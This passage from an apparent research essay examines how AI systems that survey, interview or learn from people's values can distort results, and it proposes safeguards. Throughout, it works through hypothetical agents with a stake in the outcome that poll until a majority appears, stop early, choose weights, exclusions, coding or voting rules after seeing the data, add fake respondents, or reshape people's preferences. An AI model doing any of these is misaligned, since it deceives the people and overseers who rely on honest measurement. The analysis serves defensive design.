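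Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. Comparing these two figures exaggerates how much people changed, because the single-session models were fitted to only about 60 answers each and so were noisier than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. Even for an imaginary respondent who followed one fixed rule throughout, single-session models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so the drop from 89% to 80% is a better guide to how much people changed.

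In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if it came from reflection, but both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a learner also has to ask people for their reasons.

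This instability makes preferences harder for an AI to learn. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people who were stable in both. Modelling stability doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), which also used preferences gathered over two weeks, a model for each individual did better than both a group-level and a "stability-level" model.

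Like other random error, this wavering is useful to an AI that can choose whom to ask again, but of little use to one that has to ask everyone equally often. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' close cases, 53% of answers favoured patient A. Judging by the average and the spread they report, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time. Among 100 people, about 10 would switch from A to B and about 10 from B to A. If the AI asks everyone a second time, the result is still 53%. If it asks only the people who chose B to confirm their answer, which looks like a sensible check on a difficult decision, about 10 of them switch and support for A rises to 63%.

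### Asking until the result is right

An agent can do the same with whole surveys. Suppose that support for a policy averages 48%, and that true support varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. A poll of 1,000 people adds sampling error with a standard deviation of

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) = 0.0158,

or 1.58 points. Together, the two sources give a single poll a standard deviation of √(3² + 1.58²) = 3.39 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten polls should show about

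48 + 1.54 × 3.39 = 53.2%.

If true support never moved, the best of ten would show about 48 + 1.54 × 1.58 = 50.4%.

| | True support varies daily | True support stays at 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one poll | 3.39 points | 1.58 points |
| Expected highest result in ten polls | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| Chance that one poll shows a majority | 28% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one of ten does | 96% | 66% |

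An agent that may keep polling until it gets a majority would need fewer than four polls on average if support varies daily. Larger polls hardly help. With 10,000 people in each, the best of ten would still show about 52.7%, because a bigger sample doesn't make a good day any less unusual. (Opinion on one day usually resembles opinion on the next, so a real agent would have to space its polls out to get ten fairly independent chances.)

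An AI can also exploit a single survey by choosing when to end it. Suppose the public is evenly divided and the AI collects answers in five batches of 200. After each batch, it tests all the answers so far and stops if the split differs from 50% at the 5% significance level. At that level, a single test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time.

| Answers so far | Result needed for a significant majority | Chance of a false positive by this point |
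|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.9% | 5% |
| 400 | 54.9% | 8% |
| 600 | 54.0% | 11% |
| 800 | 53.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 14% |

Five tests on separate sets of people would give at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure here is lower because each test includes the earlier answers. Half of the false positives show a majority in favour and half show a majority against, so an agent seeking a majority in favour gets a false one about 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% if it tests only once. With no limit on the number of batches, it will eventually get a significant result, though this may take a very long time. Stopping early also exaggerates the majority, since a survey that stops at a significant result after 200 people must show a majority of at least 57%.

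A learner that interprets all its evidence correctly won't fool itself in this way, but it can still gain from choosing when to stop. Take the earlier example of a council that adopts a policy whenever the AI's final belief that people favour it is above 0.55. The AI starts at 0.5 and gains from adoption. Suppose it can ask one person at a time, and that each answer shifts its belief only slightly. It stops as soon as its belief passes 0.55, and otherwise carries on until it is almost certain that people oppose the policy. Its average final belief must still be 0.5, so if p is the chance that it stops just above 0.55,

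p × 0.55 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.91. The council would adopt the policy about 91% of the time, although there is only an even chance that people favour it. That is more often than with the leading question (82.5%), and the AI doesn't have to slant its wording.

### When the AI changes what people want

An AI that works with people for months can also change their values before surveying them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. The decision is harder if it has spent the weeks in between soothing her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy.

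One model gives a person a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The designer must therefore decide which state's reward function to use when scoring each step.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure 100. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him. Converting Bob changes what he wants the AI to do, from never showing him the theories to always showing them.

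Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgment counts:

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing someone early if later satisfaction makes up for it |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Holding people to old wishes, even if it makes them miserable |
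| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Influence that this person would want, but no help in improving on that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they change | No influence, and often little action of any kind |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait, whose costs come later |
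| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Whatever that version favours |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only what all of them consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing |

They argue that existing methods already follow some of these rules implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after it may already have flattered or misled them. These comparisons depend on simplifications, but surveys raise the same issue. Surveying people only after the AI has acted counts their later views and leaves out their earlier ones, while surveying them only beforehand does the reverse.

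Suppose an AI helps run a town's home care service, and support for replacing human carers with machines rises from 30% to 60% in a year. If residents tried the machines and liked them, their later answers are better informed. If the AI spent the year telling lonely people that their carers found them a burden, most people would trust the earlier answers. The survey figures are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story about Bob can make the AI's influence seem desirable, even when the mathematics stays the same.

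*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of change in what people value that can look alike in a survey. Sometimes people learn what they wanted all along, and an AI can aim for the preferences they would have if they were well informed. But values can also change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience. The later values are then no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so better information can't settle which should count.

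An AI that always sides with a person's earlier self still has a reason to interfere. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he then scores every further step at −10. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also points out that a system tied to people's past preferences becomes increasingly misaligned as their society changes.

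An AI may also have an incentive to change whole groups of people. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which would give an AI a reason to make people more alike. If it did, a later survey would show growing agreement, which most readers would take as good news.

Carroll and colleagues, who proposed ParetoUD, concede that doing nothing may be the only behaviour it allows. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would probably often recommend inaction in practice. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable and propose limiting it. For example, an AI mustn't create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and the person, as they are at the end, mustn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.

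The converted Bob would pass that last test, since he is glad that the AI changed him. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and preventing his conversion would depend mainly on those limits. Someone also has to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. Kanwal and Tran only sketch a method, so it isn't yet clear whether their limits would allow useful help and still block the conversion.

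### Timing as a cost

Most research on when AI agents should ask for help addresses a different problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that work for one busy person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. It can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay, each search, each interruption and each answer.

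An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It also reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are correct, so the timing of a question affects how much it burdens the person but not how they answer. This is reasonable for a question about a delivery time, but much less so for one about values, where timing can change the answer. A system that only minimised the person's time might even ask at moments when people answer quickly. In Galesic and Bosnjak's survey, people answered fastest towards the end, when their ratings were also more uniform.

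In their model, an agent can also submit each question only once, so it can't keep asking until it likes the reply. It can withdraw a pending question if it finds the information elsewhere. An agent with a stake in the answer could abuse this by withdrawing a question about values whenever it expected an unwelcome answer, and claiming that old records had settled the matter.

### Taking the calendar away from the agent

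The simplest protection is to write down the dates, the number of respondents and the rule for stopping before the first answer arrives. If the designers want to be able to stop early, they can set a stricter standard for each test. With five equally spaced tests, a significance level of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. They also need a rule for postponing the survey after a shock, and somebody without a stake in the result has to apply it, because an agent with a stake could declare an emergency whenever the news was bad for its side.

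A fixed date does let the agent prepare. It can fix every complaint in the week before the survey and put off an unpopular change until the week after. Someone else can prevent this by drawing the dates at random and keeping them from the agent. A single random day could still be an unusual one, so it is better to spread the interviews out. In the polling example, 1,000 interviews on one day give a result with a standard deviation of 3.39 points. If interviewers instead question 100 people on each of ten separate days, it falls to

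√(3²/10 + 1.58²) = 1.84 points.

But random dates do little against an agent that influences people all year round. They also work less well when respondents can answer whenever they like, because the designers then control only when the invitation goes out.

Publishing every wave of a repeated survey deals with the best-of-ten problem, since readers can see the 53% next to the nine lower figures. An outsider has to register each wave before it begins. Otherwise, the AI can abandon waves that start badly and say they were only tests. The same rule should cover follow-up questions, so that the AI asks either everyone or a random selection of respondents to confirm their answers.

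Surveying the same people in repeated waves can change them. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants may have simplified their priorities because they had judged so many patients. People also drop out. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions, and those who stay may be unusually patient or interested. Recruiting new respondents for each wave would avoid both problems, but the survey could then no longer show which individuals changed their minds. Even a complete series of results cannot show whether the AI caused a steady trend.

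To measure the AI's influence on people's answers, the designers need a baseline from before the AI starts to act, and preferably a comparison group that it never reaches. If support for machine carers rises to 60% in a town with the AI but stays at 30% in similar towns without it, the AI is the likely cause. (Knowing what people would have said without the AI also helps remove its reason to steer them.) Comparison groups become hard to find once most people use the same few systems. A baseline also can't show whether the earlier or the later answer should count. The designers can ask people at the outset which kinds of change they would welcome, and keep a dated copy of their replies. This gives people's earlier selves some say over the AI's influence, but the replies can go out of date, and somebody will have to decide when people may revise them.

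## Choosing who answers and how answers are counted

Even if an outside body fixes a survey's wording and draws its dates at random, an agent with a stake in the result may still control whose answers count and how they are combined. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) looked for ways to corrupt an AI that takes its values from society as a whole. He separates standing (who counts), measurement (how the system finds out what each person values) and aggregation (how it combines those values). Someone can interfere with all three while designing the system, and also with standing and measurement while it runs.

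| | Baum's example: design | Baum's example: operation | Survey equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals | Invite people likely to agree, or make the others give up |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals | Slant the wording, or change people's views before asking |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None | Choose exclusions, weights or a voting rule to suit the result |

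(The empty case arises because Baum treats tampering with the count, for example by hacking, as a change to the design.)

The table includes killing rivals because an AI that follows the values of everyone now alive would treat the survivors' values as society's. The danger in ordinary surveys is milder. Designers usually have several defensible options, and Baum points out that they can work out which one favours the result they want and then defend it on principle. He also counts some good things as manipulation, such as encouraging people to vote. He argues that the standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from the survey, because that standard helps determine what the survey finds.

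### Whom the survey reaches

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won the popular vote by more than 24 points, and introductory statistics classes still teach the poll as a warning about biased samples, according to The New Republic. Peverill Squire (1988) re-examined the poll using a 1937 Gallup survey that asked people whether they had received a ballot and returned it. Landon supporters were over-represented on the mailing list, and they were also more likely to reply. If everyone on the list had replied, the magazine would at least have predicted the right winner.

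Pollsters try to correct such imbalances with weights. Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger and older adults, and that 60% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones support a plan, so true support is 50%. A survey of 1,000 reaches 700 younger people and 300 older ones. It finds 420 + 120 = 540 supporters, or 54%. Each person's weight is their group's share of the town divided by its share of the sample, which is 50/70 = 0.71 for younger people and 50/30 = 1.67 for older ones. The weighted count is

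0.714 × 420 + 1.667 × 120 = 300 + 200 = 500,

and the estimate returns to 50%. The correction costs some precision, because the result now depends heavily on 300 people. It is about as precise as an unweighted survey of 840.

Weighting can correct only for measured differences. Suppose the AI sends invitations through its own app, and 50% of the older people who use the app favour the plan, a higher share than among other people their age. The weighted estimate is then 55%, even though the sample matches the town's ages. Dropouts can also skew the result. If 500 supporters and 500 opponents start a questionnaire, and a tedious page makes 10% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents give up, 450 of the remaining 850 people are supporters, or 53%. An AI that knows which people are likely to give up can place the tedious page where it shifts the result.

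Extreme weights give a few respondents great influence. Scientific American describes a 2016 election poll in which one man's answers counted up to 300 times as much as those of the least-weighted respondent.

### Five estimates from one poll

In September 2016 the *New York Times* tested how much the analysis alone could matter. It gave four teams the raw data from a poll of 867 people in Florida, and asked each to estimate Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, who belonged to one of the teams, lists the results alongside the pollster's own:

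| Analysts | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton by 4 points |
| Franklin | Clinton by 3 |
| Ruffini | Clinton by 1 |
| *New York Times* and Siena College | Clinton by 1 |
| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump by 1 |

Gelman's team differed mainly because it weighted by party registration. The sample had more registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters, so the team gave them less weight. It based that expectation on voters in 2012, adjusted for changes since then, and other analysts could reasonably have expected something else.

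Gelman thinks the spread looks larger than it is. The five leads have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is only about 1 point on either candidate's share, since a point gained by one candidate is usually lost by the other. With 867 respondents, ordinary sampling error on the lead is more than 6 points either way. But surveying more people would shrink the sampling error without settling a disagreement about what the electorate looks like.

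Trump won Florida by about 1 point that November. One result can't show whose method was best, especially for a poll taken seven weeks earlier.

A reader of Gelman's post observed that these teams worked separately and had no stake in the result, unlike a single researcher who runs all the models while looking for an effect. An agent with a stake in the result resembles that researcher. If it can include or omit each of five variables in the weights, it has 2⁵ = 32 versions to try and can report the one it likes best. Leaving the data unadjusted doesn't solve the problem, because modern polls, according to Gelman, typically have no reasonable unadjusted figure to use instead.

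### Respondents with a stake of their own

Respondents may also want a particular result, and some will answer accordingly. Suppose an AI asks 100 residents to rank three uses for an empty plot:

- 40 people rank the park first, then the library, then the pool.
- 35 rank the pool first, then the library, then the park.
- 25 rank the library first, then the pool, then the park.

If the option with the most first choices wins, the park wins with 40. But the 25 library supporters like the park least. If they claim to prefer the pool, it wins by 60 to 40, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

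Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that changing the rule can't remove this problem altogether. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either the same person's ranking always decides the winner, or in some situation somebody can get a result they like better by giving a false ranking.

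To gain from a false answer, a person has to care about the outcome, believe the survey will affect it, and know roughly how others will answer. So the theorem doesn't show that most survey answers are dishonest, or that people are usually worse off for being honest. With two options and majority rule, nobody can gain by lying. The same can be true of questions about amounts. Suppose a council asks how much to spend on parks, and each resident wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. If the council uses the average, a resident who wants 60 can raise a low average by saying 100. If it uses the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, anyone already above the middle gains nothing by going higher. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people may rank the options in any order.

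The theorem also doesn't directly cover a survey that reports opinions without choosing anything. But respondents may expect a politician or an AI to act on the report, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

An agent can encourage strategic answers by telling people the current results. For example, if it wants the pool to win, it can truthfully tell the library's supporters that the library is in third place. Withholding early results from both respondents and the agent prevents this, though people can still guess them.

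The wish to teach an AI can change how people behave when money is at stake, as well as how they rate things. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants gave up money to reject unfair offers more often than people who hadn't been told this, even when they would never face the AI themselves. They still did so when they came back to play again and heard that their choices would no longer train an AI.

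A learner that treated these choices as ordinary behaviour would overestimate how much money people give up to punish unfairness. But for finding out how people want an AI to behave, the altered choices may be the better evidence, since participants gave up money to teach it. The designers have to decide which of the two they want to measure and then tell every participant the same thing, because an agent that chose whom to tell could shift the result without changing the question.

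### Fabricated answers

False answers can also come from AI agents posing as people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that one such agent had completed online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. He concluded in the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls taken just before the 2024 presidential election.

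These numbers are small because close results are fragile. Suppose 490 of 1,000 people favour a policy. If somebody adds 21 false answers in favour, support becomes

(490 + 21) / (1,000 + 21) = 511 / 1,021 = 50.05%,

which is a majority. Changing existing answers takes even fewer, since switching 11 from "no" to "yes" gives 501 out of 1,000. A council could protect itself by acting only on a majority too large to be a plausible accident of sampling. At the usual 5% significance level, the agent would then need about 85 added answers instead of 21.

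Weighting can increase the effect of false answers. Suppose weighted support is 49%, and young men make up 10% of the town but only 20 of the 1,000 respondents. Ten of those 20 are in favour. If six false respondents pose as young men and answer in favour, support in the group rises from 50% to 62% (16 of 26), and overall support rises to 50.2%. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists a surprising number of participants from highly underrepresented groups as a warning sign of false participation, along with identically built email addresses and similar internet addresses.

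Researchers disagree about how often AI agents answer real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed much less than his title claimed. His agent completed surveys when someone gave it the link, without having to join a survey company's panel, build up a credible history or evade the company's checks on devices and suspicious patterns. They also criticise him for withholding his code, and distinguish AI agents from people who use a chatbot to help write their answers. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

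In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove that an AI wrote anything, since people also copy questions to look things up. Ordinary fraud may be the larger problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found a global trade in survey accounts and concluded that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English and want the money.

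The best measurements so far come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests flagged many agents and almost no people. Some of the others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people as AI.

Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five good tests. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The samples were small, between 76 and 205 people each, and some who failed may have been humans who pasted text or looked up answers. But the suspect responses raised Mechanical Turk's average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. When the researchers removed those responses, the average fell from 2.33 to 1.22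 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average of 0.86.

One agent escaped detection every time, though its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. Zhang and colleagues consider this a remote threat because the agent cost $6.23 for each survey that paid $1. People who fill in surveys for money would therefore lose money by using it, but somebody who wants to change the result doesn't need to make a profit, and 21 answers would cost only $131. An AI that helps to run the survey would also know which tests the survey uses, and if the AI stores the answers, it can add some without imitating anyone.

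False answers do harm even when nobody wants a particular result. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (2026) that an AI agent can answer questions about shampoo fluently and at length without having used any. An AI that learned its values from a survey containing such answers would be learning partly from another AI.

### Exclusions, coding and aggregation

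An agent can also shift the result when it cleans the data. In the survey with 490 supporters and 510 opponents, removing 21 opponents leaves 490 against 489, the same one-vote majority that adding 21 false supporters would produce. The agent needs an excuse for each removal, which a poor test for fake respondents can provide. If the test wrongly fails 16% of real people and the agent applies it only to opponents, the agent removes about 82 of them and support rises to 53%. Applying the test to everyone prevents this, but an agent that can choose among a dozen tests after seeing the answers can still pick one that happens to fail more opponents. Removing inconsistent raters as quality control can also shift a result.

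Open answers have to be sorted into categories before anyone can count them. Suppose 450 of 1,000 people clearly support a plan, 450 clearly oppose it, and 100 write something like "fine, if it doesn't cost too much". An AI that codes 60 of these 100 as support and 40 as opposition reports 51% in favour. If it codes 40 as support and 60 as opposition, it reports 49%. Each decision would look reasonable to someone who checked only that one. If two coders who don't know what the survey is for worked separately, their disagreements would show how many of the 100 are a matter of judgment.

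The rule for combining answers can matter even more. With the 100 honest rankings of the park, the pool and the library, three ordinary voting rules produce three different winners:

| Rule | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | Park | It has 40, against 35 for the pool and 25 for the library |
| Run-off between the top two | Pool | It beats the park by 60 to 40 |
| Whichever option beats each of the others in a direct vote | Library | It beats the park by 60 to 40 and the pool by 65 to 35 |

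So an agent allowed to choose the rule after seeing these rankings can get whichever result it prefers. It can do this without anyone giving a false answer or leaving the sample, and each rule has respectable defenders.

Training on ratings involves a similar but less visible choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard method, in which developers pool comparisons from raters with different preferences and fit one reward function to all of them. Each comparison counts equally, so raters who make more comparisons have more influence. Suppose 60 raters prefer brief replies and 40 prefer detailed ones. If each makes one comparison, brief replies win 60% of the time. If the 40 make two comparisons each, detailed replies win 80 of 140, or 57%, and the reward model learns to score them higher. An agent could cause this by sending more comparisons to the raters it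 agrees with. Giving each rater equal total weight would prevent this, but the model would still favour the larger group.

### AI agents as analysts

An AI may also bias an analysis without any stake in the outcome. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave agents based on four language models the same numbers under different descriptions. In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "X". Yang had first established that all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

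The exposure in these records did cause cancer, and an agent could find this by adjusting for age, earlier illness and similar background facts. But the records also included later measurements, such as follow-up visits, and adjusting for those made the harm look smaller because they lay partly between the exposure and the disease. Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the records described alcohol, but not when they described the vaccine. Similar gaps appeared when the data concerned election fraud in Venezuela or the United States, and military success by Turkey or China. Yang ran the main experiment 1,800 times across the three subjects and ten versions of each dataset.

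A careful analyst should demand more evidence for a surprising claim, so a difference in conclusions isn't necessarily a fault. Yang therefore looked at how the agents worked. Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on the later measurements in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs. That could reflect a sincere belief that vaccines and alcohol act on the body differently, but then the agents should make the same choices whatever the data showed. To test this, Yang built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the later measurements made it look harmful. With these records, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 relied on those measurements in 12% and 20% of alcohol runs, respectively, and in no vaccine runs. They seem to have chosen their method partly for the conclusion it produced. However, Claude Opus 4.8 no longer relied on the later measurements, whether the exposure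 was described as a vaccine or as alcohol, and Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

More precise instructions helped. Yang tested this with GLM-5.2:

| Instructions | Found harm: vaccine | Found harm: alcohol | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 12% | 100% | 88 |
| Also states exactly which effect to estimate | 28% | 100% | 72 |
| Also labels the later measurements as "post-exposure" | 46% | 100% | 54 |

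The remaining gap is large but not inevitable. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same verdicts under every description in the medical and military tasks, and showed only a limited effect in the election task. From its records, it seems to have often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results agreed with its beliefs.

The tasks didn't reward an agent for reaching one conclusion over another, so this wasn't steering. A survey can therefore go wrong even after its designers have removed every reason to steer. Yang didn't test surveys, but an AI that already believes most people want stricter rules would face the same kind of choices in deciding which respondents to exclude and how to interpret "fine, if it doesn't cost too much".

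### Protecting the sample and the count

In a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random from a list, so everybody on it has a known chance of selection and neither the agent nor the respondents choose who is invited. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI respondents are a much greater threat where anyone can opt in than where researchers select people beforehand, and that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the threat. Westwood also recommended a return to such methods. But they are slow and expensive, and many people refuse to take part. The response rate for Pew Research Center telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. An agent that manages the follow-up calls can stop once the people it wants have answered, so the designers should fix the number of attempts in advance and forbid substitutes for people who don't respond.

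Identity checks make it harder to invent respondents. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says that most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human, whereas Rothschild and colleagues say that companies such as Prolific check devices and follow each member's behaviour over time. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that platforms differ enough for each description to be true of some. But a check at enrolment shows only that a real person opened the account. The participants who copied and pasted in the pilot study came from Prolific, which advertises that it checks participants' identities.

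Identity checks also reduce respondents' privacy. People may hide an unpopular opinion, or refuse to take part, if a survey ties their answers to a passport. An agent with a stake in the result could reward or threaten people if it knows how they answered. To prevent this, a separate organisation can check identities and issue single-use codes, so that neither it nor the survey holds both names and answers. This fails if the two share their records, or if someone's age, street and job are enough to identify them. It also leaves out people who have no documents.

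Designers can limit the analyst's freedom by registering a plan with an outside body before any answers arrive. The plan has to cover exclusions, weights, coding and the rule for combining answers. Some evidence that this matters comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed in those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

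A plan in ordinary prose may leave too many choices open, as GLM-5.2's remaining gap of 54 points suggests. The designers can instead write the analysis as a program, test it on invented answers, and run it unchanged on the real ones. When they sometimes need to change the analysis, for instance because a software fault lost a day's responses, they should publish the result with and without the change. Whoever writes the plan must not have seen pilot results that show which rule favours which side.

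Releasing the raw data lets other people check how much the result depends on the analysis. In a project by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. If only one team had analyzed the records, readers would have seen only one of these conclusions. Outside analysts can't do much about convincing false answers, because they are already in the data. To catch them, someone has to contact a random sample of respondents and confirm that they exist and took part, which again requires someone to hold their names.

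Several AI analysts may be less independent than they look. Yang's four agents came from different developers, yet they agreed on which medical claim was most likely and which was least, and on the same two elections. Averaging their conclusions could therefore preserve a bias they share. Hiding the subject may be a better precaution. When Yang called the exposure "X", the agents' conclusions generally fell between those for alcohol and the vaccine. A survey's designers could likewise give the analyst a file about "policy X" and "group A". This would work for tick-box answers, but an analyst coding open replies will see at once what the survey is about.

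## Letting an AI conduct the interview or write the options

An AI that conducts the interview can change what people say, while one that only codes their open replies can misread them but not change them. The interviewer chooses each question after reading the previous answer. It can press for detail, sum up what someone seems to think, reassure a nervous respondent or suggest an answer to someone who is stuck. So each person gets a slightly different survey, and nobody has approved its exact wording in advance.

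This helps an interested agent in a way that a fixed questionnaire doesn't. Suppose a question has two wordings, A and B. Of every 100 people, 30 say yes to both and 30 say no to both, while 20 say yes only to A and 20 say yes only to B. Support is 50% whichever wording everyone hears, and a split-ballot experiment would find no difference. But after ten minutes of conversation, an interviewer may be able to guess which wording suits each person. If it guesses correctly for three-quarters of the 40 people who could go either way, support becomes

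30 + 0.75 × 40 = 60%,

and with perfect guesses it could report anything from 30% to 70%. An interviewer could do the same with the software questions in PluriHarms, where the effects of the wording also cancelled out.

### How an AI-led interview works

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) built one of the more restricted systems. The researchers write the main questions and some sample follow-ups. One component checks whether the person has already answered the next main question, and another rewords the question to fit what they have said. A third writes a follow-up after each reply, up to a set limit. All three run on a small language model on the researchers' own server.

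Other designs let the AI write more of the interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model wrote even the opening questions separately for each participant, within a fixed list of subjects. It then read the ten answers and asked three to five follow-ups that quoted the participant. Questions on the same subject were much closer in meaning than questions on different subjects, so the interviews were similar in content. But questions with similar meanings can still get different answers, as happened with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor".

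An AI often summarises the interviews afterwards, and its summaries can be badly wrong. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, had a language model summarise why people thought undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States. In one run, it rated family and humanitarian concerns as a very common reason and the lack of a criminal record as a moderately common one. When the model labelled each reply separately, 13.5% gave the first reason and 48.6% gave the second. The researchers checked 300 of these labels and found only 4 clearly wrong and 16 doubtful. A designer should therefore have the AI label each reply and then count the labels, since an overall impression could make a minority's reason look widespread.

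### Fuller answers, and perhaps franker ones

Guven and colleagues interviewed 41 university students by text about times they had needed help with their studies. They randomly assigned each student to either an AI interviewer or one of two people with some training in interviewing.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
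| Characters written per answer | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| People who skipped any question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it took about 3 seconds to write a question, while the human interviewers took about 39. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points in specificity. Guven and colleagues also expect human interviewers to do better face to face, where they can build trust. They can't tell why only the AI's respondents skipped questions. Refusing a machine may feel less rude, or the follow-ups may have become tiresome. In a survey of values, a skipped question may be better than an answer given out of politeness, unless supporters and opponents skip at different rates.

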